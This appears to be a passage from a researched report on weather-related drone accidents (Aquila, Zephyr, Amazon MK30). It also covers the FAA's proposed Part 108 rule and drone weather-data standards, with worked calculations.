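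The NTSB report does not give a forecast for the flight. Facebook wrote afterwards that the aircraft had met "higher-than-expected wind conditions", according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook's solar-powered internet drone crash-landed due to wind*. But the crew had known for more than half an hour that the wind was over their limit. techyes' *Facebook drone crash aquila wing failure ntsb report* (2016) says that the engineers had planned a 30-minute flight but extended it to collect data while the desert heated. The NTSB does not mention this decision. If this account is right, Aquila would have landed at about 06:40 under the original plan, before the practice approach began.

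Facebook itself worked out how the wing had failed, and the NTSB adopted its analysis. The NTSB's *Docket Contents* (2016) lists only one document in the public file, the operator's 11-page accident form. The failure sequence is physically plausible, but outsiders cannot check the loads against the flight data.

### Zephyr's climb over Western Australia

Zephyr is meant to fly above the weather, between 60,000 and 74,000 feet, where the air is usually stable. It does some of the work of a satellite. One stayed up for 25 days in 2018, and Airbus was aiming for more than 100. But it climbs at only about 5,000 feet per hour, so it can take up to 10 hours to get through the weather below. It weighs about 65 kg and has a wingspan of 25 metres, and four or five people launch it by hand while jogging into a light wind.

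ATSB's *In-flight break-up involving Airbus Zephyr unmanned aerial vehicle* (2020), the report by Australia's transport accident investigators, describes a launch from Wyndham on 28 September 2019. The crew had postponed it the day before because of the surface wind. Forecasts from several weather services were too coarse for such a sensitive aircraft and remote location, so the crew also used measurements from their own weather balloons and experience from earlier flights, which had been over deserts in the northern hemisphere.

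The forecast showed no storms, but it did show likely areas of turbulence, some caused by hills, and a layer of rising and sinking air just below 11,000 feet. The crew said the turbulence "was not expected to be unmanageable". On the ground it was 29 °C with a wind of 2 to 4 knots, within the launch limits of 40 °C and 5 knots. Zephyr took off at 21:43.

About an hour later, at 5,200 feet, the aircraft rolled 15 degrees to the right without a command, probably because of warm air rising from a dry salt lake. By the time it had recovered, it was flying in roughly the opposite direction. A slow aircraft turns very quickly when it banks. In a steady turn,

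turn rate = g × tan(bank angle) ÷ airspeed,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At an assumed airspeed of 10 metres per second, a bank of 15 degrees turns the aircraft around in 12 seconds. An airliner at 250 metres per second would need five minutes.

The crew kept climbing towards the north, where they expected smoother air. They increased power against the headwind, but Zephyr's ground speed fell to about 1 knot. At that speed Zephyr would take more than half an hour to cover a kilometre, so it could hardly escape rough air that stayed over the same hills or lake bed.

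At 23:07, at 8,700 feet, Zephyr rolled 14 degrees to the right and then 17 degrees to the left. It recovered again but lost about 1,000 feet over the next seven minutes as the crew tried to steer it to calmer air. At about 23:15 it rolled right for a third time and was slow to recover. The airspeed passed its structural limit, and even full left rudder could not level the wings. The aircraft entered a spiral dive, and about a minute later both wings broke near the middle of their span.

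Zephyr's design may have made the roll harder to stop. It has no ailerons, so it has to level its wings indirectly, with the rudder or by giving one motor more power than the other. In the 12-second turn described above, the outer wingtip would also move about a third faster than the middle of the aircraft, and the inner wingtip about a third slower. The faster side produces more lift, which tends to steepen the bank.

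The ATSB found that the air was too rough for the aircraft to stay under control. It did not fault the crew, who had followed their procedures. However, the first roll, 27 minutes before the second, was a warning that the air was rougher than planned for.

The forecast seems to have been wrong about the height of the turbulence as well as its strength. Airbus did not launch if the layer of rising and sinking air was more than 1,500 feet deep. If this layer was within the limit and reached 11,000 feet, its base was no lower than about 9,500 feet. Zephyr was in serious trouble 800 feet below that. Either the layer was deeper than the crew thought or the turbulence had another cause, such as the hills.

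The measures to protect people on the ground worked much better than the weather planning. Airbus had chosen Wyndham because few people live there, and during the flight its software kept predicting where the aircraft would fall if it failed. After the wings broke, the aircraft shut off its battery charging to reduce the risk of fire. It came down inside the predicted area, 5.5 km from the airport.

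### The Amazon drones at Pendleton

The MK30 is a much sturdier aircraft. It weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg), according to an FAA environmental document. It rises vertically on six propellers and then flies on its wings. It takes off, navigates and lands without a pilot's input.

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that one drone dropped a package at a mock house, flew back, began its landing sequence and cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Without air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds, too little time for a remote supervisor to understand the problem and restart the motors.

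A drone should cut power to its propellers after landing, because spinning propellers can injure people and tip the drone over. These drones cut power in the air because they had "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to an NTSB statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). The NTSB traced the wrong altitude reading to the new software.

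The MK30 measures its height with lidar, by timing the reflection of a laser pulse from the ground:

height = speed of light × time ÷ 2.

DroneDJ reports that the update had increased the lidar's sensitivity. From 217 feet (66 metres), the lidar's light takes 440 billionths of a second to reach the ground and return. A raindrop 30 cm below the sensor would reflect some of it back in 2 billionths. Software normally has to ignore such faint, early reflections. If an update makes it more sensitive, it may treat one as the reflection from the ground and calculate a height of 30 cm.

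Like the fault suspected in SQ321's radar, this one produced a believable reading and no warning, but the reading was easy to disprove. A drone descending at 3 metres per second needs 22 seconds to come down from 66 metres, so its altitude could not suddenly drop to zero. Software could reject such a jump, or compare the lidar reading with air pressure, which also indicates altitude.

### Whether it was raining

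Bloomberg's first article on the crashes, as quoted by GeekWire, reported a software problem "related to the light rain the aircraft were flying through". In May 2025, citing NTSB documents, Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more likely to give wrong readings in rain. But in November 2025, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there had been no rain in the area that day.

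The NTSB's stated cause does not settle whether rain contributed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the agency's database entry for case WPR25LA063, lists the cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, with no mention of rain. The entry lists the weather as "VMC", or visual meteorological conditions, which only means a pilot could have seen well enough to fly without instruments, as is often the case in light rain.

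Both accounts could be partly right. The NTSB documents may have described a weakness that rain can expose, while the weather records showed a dry day. Light rain can also fall on a test range and miss the nearest weather station. Amazon acknowledged a similar weakness while the drones were grounded in early 2025, writing that dust near Phoenix could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to wrong altitude data.

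The evidence for the software fault is strong, but the timing suggests that the update needed a trigger. The first drone had flown out and delivered its package with the new software before it failed. The trigger could have been rain, or it could have been the landing sequence, if the software only began checking for a touchdown at that point.

### The missing landing switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that the ground pushed in on landing. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that these "squat switches" might have prevented the crashes. One of them said that the software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors (the two switches and the lidar) agreed. A false lidar reading could therefore have stopped the propellers only if a switch had failed too. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, which drops packages from about 13 feet instead of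 landing in customers' gardens.

Suppose the lidar falsely indicates the ground on one flight in 10,000, and each switch sticks in the landed position on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the chance of a false landing depends on how the software combines the sensors:

| Rule for registering a landing | Chance of a false landing |
|---|---:|
| The lidar alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any one of the three sensors | about 1 in 480 |
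| Any two of the three sensors | about 1 in 830,000 |

Extra sensors therefore make the aircraft safer only if its software combines their readings by the right rule. An experimental air taxi built by Aurora Flight Sciences had squat switches to detect weight on its landing gear, but its software also registered a landing if it detected a sharp jolt. In June 2019, in clear and calm weather at Manassas, Virginia, airframe vibration exceeded the jolt threshold during a descent. The software slowed the lift motors to idle and the aircraft fell onto the runway, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that accident. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which could have shown that it was still in the air, but the software did not use it to detect the ground in that test.

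Amazon called Bloomberg's article misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found other ways to do the switches' job and now used several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause a crash, but she declined to explain how. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025.

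Amazon is right that nobody has shown the old switches would have worked on the new drone. But if Bloomberg's one source for the two-of-three rule described it correctly, the rule would have guarded against this failure. Amazon's own remedy also avoids depending on a single sensor.

### What a better forecast could have changed

Zephyr is the clearest case of weather that its operator had not foreseen. The crew could have waited for another evening, as they had the day before, and a short delay matters little on a mission meant to last 100 days. Even a forecast that wrongly ruled out half of all safe evenings would delay the launch by only one safe evening on average. The forecast would have needed to predict only that the air between 5,000 and 9,000 feet would be too rough about an hour after launch, not the individual eddies.

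Airbus responded by developing tools to forecast local weather in more detail. There is some reason to doubt that these will be enough, because Airbus had already improved its forecasting after losing another Zephyr at Wyndham in March 2019, and the next flight was the one lost in September. The ATSB also noted that Airbus was still learning the aircraft's structural limits, and even a perfect turbulence forecast is of little use to an operator that does not know how much turbulence the aircraft can survive.

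Aquila met wind that was too strong for its wing and autopilot. The crew had a measurement of that wind, which is better than a forecast, but the aircraft was already in the air and had to land. Once the wind had passed the limit and the desert was heating up, conditions were likely to get worse if the crew waited. With a forecast, they could have known to land earlier. For example, if the wind is rising by 1 knot every five minutes and an approach takes six minutes, as Aquila's did, the crew must start the approach before the wind reaches 5.8 knots to touch down below 7. No forecast could have predicted the last gust, so the aircraft also needed a stronger wing, more drag or a gentler autopilot.

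A perfect rain forecast would have helped the MK30s only if it had rained and Amazon had already known that the new software could misread rain. But if Amazon had known that, it could have corrected the software. Spraying water under the sensor before the first flight would have been more useful than checking the weather.

The MK30 also responds to unexpected weather by switching to vertical flight, looking for a clear spot and landing. That could not help at Pendleton, because the software had already registered a landing. Weather has not been the reported cause of the drone's later accidents. FLYING reports that two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025, and that another cut an internet cable in Texas the following month. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that one hit power lines and a garage near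 Detroit in November 2026. Drones that run the same software can all fail in the same way until someone stops the fleet. At both Pendleton and the crane, a second drone repeated the first one's failure within minutes.

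## The proposed US rule for drones flown out of sight

US companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight, as Amazon does with the MK30, often need individual waivers or exemptions from the FAA. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would replace most of them. The company would be responsible for judging whether the weather is suitable for each flight, using the manufacturer's limits and outside data services. But most of the country has no weather station close enough to show whether conditions are within a drone's limits, and the industry standard for drone weather data is still being revised.

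### A rule due in December 2026

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes "performance-based regulations", which set a result and let operators choose how to achieve it. Congress gave the agency 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

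The final text is not public and may differ from the proposal, which drew more than 3,000 comments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In January 2026, the FAA asked for further comments only on right of way and devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, not on weather.

### From a pilot to a company

Under Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, a licensed pilot keeps the aircraft in sight. Visibility must be at least 3 miles, and the drone must stay at least 500 feet below any cloud and 2,000 feet to the side of it. The pilot should use the nearest weather station that represents the local terrain, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.51 Operating limitations for small unmanned aircraft*. If there is no local report, the pilot must find another reliable way to determine visibility and distance from clouds before flying.

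These limits mainly exist so the pilot can see the drone and any nearby aircraft. They set no maximum wind. They keep a drone out of icing cloud, but not out of freezing rain below the cloud.

Part 108 would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), and the people running the flights would not need pilot certificates, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight* (2025). Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would monitor individual flights and intervene if necessary. The maximum height would be 400 feet above the ground, according to the agricultural pilots' association NAAA.

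For lower-risk work, a company would need only a permit, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. To fly larger, heavier or faster drones, or a larger fleet, the company would need a certificate. To get one, it would have to set up a training programme and a formal system for managing safety risks.

The FAA licenses airline captains and dispatchers, but under Part 108 each company would decide how to train its staff. In *The Fine Print of Part 108*, Ernst worries that companies competing on price would set the standard at "just good enough". In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former dispatcher, objects that supervisors and coordinators would only have to be "familiar" with airspace and flight restrictions. Duquette wants the FAA to examine and certify them as it does dispatchers.

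AirData's *Part 108* says one coordinator could monitor several drones at once. Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent, plans for up to 20 drones per pilot under an older approval process, according to a Federal Register notice (2024). A storm can reach all 20 together, whereas a mechanical fault usually affects one. If a coordinator needed 30 seconds to decide what to do with each drone, the last decision would come after ten minutes, when a storm's gust front moving at 30 knots would have covered 5 nautical miles. The coordinator would need a single command that lands the whole fleet, or the drones' software would have to make the decision.

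### Limits set by the manufacturer

Under Part 108, the FAA would accept a manufacturer's declaration that a drone meets recognised industry standards instead of certifying each design. Operators would have to follow the manufacturer's instructions and meet preflight requirements, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The instructions would normally include the drone's limits for wind, rain and temperature, so the manufacturer would make part of the judgement that airline rules leave to the captain.

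Ernst asks who would check these declarations, and warns that manufacturers may help write the standards they declare they have met. Outside checks can miss hazards too. The FAA checked the ATR 72's icing tests, but the tests left out the large drops that brought down American Eagle flight 4184.

The FAA's earlier approvals of individual drone designs dealt with weather more directly. In slides on the process, Pellicano defines adverse weather as rain, snow and icing. A manufacturer has had to show that its drone can fly safely in each of these conditions it wants approval for. For the others, it has had to write limits that keep the drone out of them, or give the drone a way to detect and escape them.

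Wing has not asked for approval to fly in known icing, and a faster approval route that Pellicano describes excludes icing altogether. But a ban on flying in known icing works only if someone knows about the ice, and perhaps nobody would know about ice at 400 feet over a field 20 miles from the nearest weather station.

Duquette also criticises the proposal for requiring operators to mitigate hazards without listing the hazards or specifying how far to reduce the risk. If that is right, each company would have to decide how close the forecast wind can be to the drone's limit before cancelling a flight, how old its weather data may be, and what the drone should do if the wind exceeds the limit in mid-flight, as happened to Aquila.

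### Which weather sources count

Airlines have less freedom to choose their weather data. Within the 48 contiguous states, FAA rules still allow an airline to control a flight only with weather reports from the National Weather Service or a source that the Weather Service has approved. The FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026) explains that this no longer works because the Weather Service transferred its responsibility for airport weather observations to the FAA between 2013 and 2015 and has no formal process for approving other sources for airlines. An airline that wants to use another source typically has to ask for an exemption.

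In May 2026 the FAA proposed to approve weather sources itself, and took comments until 22 June. The change would make it easier for airlines to use private weather stations and for the FAA to approve "analyzed weather", an estimate that software makes from other data when an airport has no working sensor. An FAA panel studied such estimates in 2024 and judged the risk low, as long as operators allow for the age of the data and for how much the estimates differ from sensor readings. Forecasts would still have to come from the Weather Service or another approved source.

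The FAA would certify data providers under a companion rule, Part 146. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, an operator could act as its own provider, though Ernst says the operator would still need the FAA's certificate.

PolicyRisk lists two traffic services that several kinds of flight would have to use. One plans routes so that drones stay apart, and the other checks that each drone keeps to its route. Zoldi reports in *Weathering the AAM Revolution* that, according to Don Berchoff, who runs the weather company TruWeather, the proposal also recognises weather as a service for certified providers. A company could then buy certified weather data, but would not necessarily have to. The traffic and weather services would also need to exchange data, because a drone that turns away from a storm leaves its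 planned route.

### The gap between airports

An airport weather report covers wind, visibility, cloud height, temperature, humidity and pressure at one place. Only about 3 percent of US airspace lies within 5 nautical miles of an approved report, according to an FAA figure that Zoldi cites. A circle with that radius covers 79 square nautical miles. If the circles did not overlap, each station would on average have to represent

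79 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2,600 square nautical miles,

which is a square about 51 nautical miles wide.

Drone operators surveyed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that airport weather reports were a poor guide to conditions at launch sites 10 to 30 miles away, where hills, vegetation and water affect the local weather. Campbell (2017) also found much less weather information for low altitudes than for the heights where crewed aircraft usually fly. Weather balloons measure the air above the ground, but the Weather Service normally launches them only twice a day.

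On 16 January 2026, TruWeather's lidars measured the wind about 250 feet above the ground around Dallas and Fort Worth. The wind was 16 knots at Waxahachie, 22 at Roanoke and 30 at Plano. The best government model had predicted 27 knots at Roanoke and 21 at Plano, so it was wrong about which of the two was windier. Berchoff, who sells such measurements, chose this example. He says errors are usually smaller, but errors of 5 to 10 knots are common enough to affect planning.

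Such an error matters for a drone with a small battery. At its maximum cruise speed of 68 knots, Wing's drone would take 6.4 minutes to fly 5 nautical miles into a 21-knot headwind. A 30-knot headwind would lengthen the flight to 7.9 minutes, increasing both time and energy use by about 24 percent. An operator that cannot rule out the stronger wind has to keep more battery charge in reserve, carry less or fly shorter routes.

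TruWeather runs a finer model that calculates how wind flows around buildings, in steps of 250 metres or less. The added detail does not solve the problem by itself, because the model takes its starting wind from the government model, and the flow around buildings can amplify any error in that wind. The company plans to correct the model with lidar measurements and to test wind sensors on working drones.

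More stations would help only if their readings were correct. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the FAA plans to let pilots, meteorologists and the public report faulty stations, and to show the status of automated stations online. But someone has to notice the fault first, as with SQ321's radar. An automated fleet could look for faults by comparing each station's wind readings with the wind its drones measure nearby.

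### A standard for drone weather data

ASTM International, an organisation that publishes industry standards, has produced the first standard for drone weather data, F3673. It applies to the companies that supply the data and sets requirements for the data instead of certifying each sensor. A cheap weather station and an expensive lidar can both qualify if their data are good enough. Zoldi lists four things the standard covers:

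- **Accuracy** is how close a value must be to the truth, for example within 2 knots of the real wind.
- **Latency** is the delay between measuring the weather and delivering the data.
- **Traceability** means that someone can follow a value back to the instrument that produced it.
- **Metadata** record where, when and how someone made the measurement.

Recording the time of measurement would prevent hidden delays like those in datalink radar pictures. Accuracy is harder to use because a measurement may be accurate only at the sensor's location. Even a perfect reading at Plano would have been 14 knots too high for Waxahachie. Operators also need to know how far from the sensor they can use a value, or how much uncertainty to add with distance.

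ASTM is revising the standard to include a method providers could use to show that they comply with Part 146. TruWeather helped write the standard, so it has the same conflict of interest that Ernst sees when manufacturers write their own standards.

### The European approach

In the European Union, a company that wants to fly drones out of sight usually submits a risk assessment to its national aviation authority. Under the standard method, called SORA, the operator should define measurable environmental limits for safe flight and keep to them. The authority can then question a wind limit before the first flight, whereas Part 108 would rely more on the manufacturer's declaration. EU rules for managed drone airspace, known as U-space, also list what a weather service must provide, including wind and gusts, cloud height, visibility, temperature, and signs of storms and rain. Each country decides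 where drones must use such a service. The rules require the information to be up to date and reliable but, much like the US proposal, set no numerical standard for its accuracy.

### Fixed limits or performance targets

The drone industry mainly wants a predictable rule. Its trade association, AUVSI, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions makes it hard to expand. Duquette accepts performance-based rules but wants them to include measurable thresholds. For example, she suggests that the radio link to the drone should work more than 99 percent of the time, but she proposes no equivalent figure for weather.

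Groups that represent crewed aircraft are more worried about collisions. Under the proposal, aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in many places. The helicopter association VAI asks whether everyone already flying at low altitude would remain as safe. Weather also affects this risk, because helicopters fly lower to stay beneath low cloud, which brings them closer to the heights that drones use.

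Weather specialists start from what the aircraft can withstand. In slides on drones' needs, Pearson asks which observations and forecasts a drone would need in order to avoid any wind, rain, ice or snow that it cannot tolerate. Pearson also notes that larger aircraft may tolerate more.

This is a good reason not to set one wind limit for every drone. Aquila's 7-knot test limit would needlessly ground a sturdy delivery drone, and a limit that suited a 600 kg aircraft could allow a much lighter one to fly in wind that would destroy it. But an inspector can check compliance with a numerical limit far more easily than with a general duty to mitigate hazards.

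The FAA could combine the two approaches by fixing the acceptable risk and letting each operator decide how to stay within it. Suppose a drone has a tested wind limit of 25 knots, and the rule allows a 1 percent chance that the wind will exceed it. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 knots, the highest forecast wind in which the drone may fly is

25 − 2.33 × 5 ≈ 13 knots.

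If local sensors reduced the standard deviation of the forecast error to 2 knots, the drone could fly in forecast winds of up to 20 knots. Operators could choose between paying for better data and cancelling more flights. An inspector could check the claimed error by comparing past forecasts with measured winds, but on most routes someone would first have to install the sensors.
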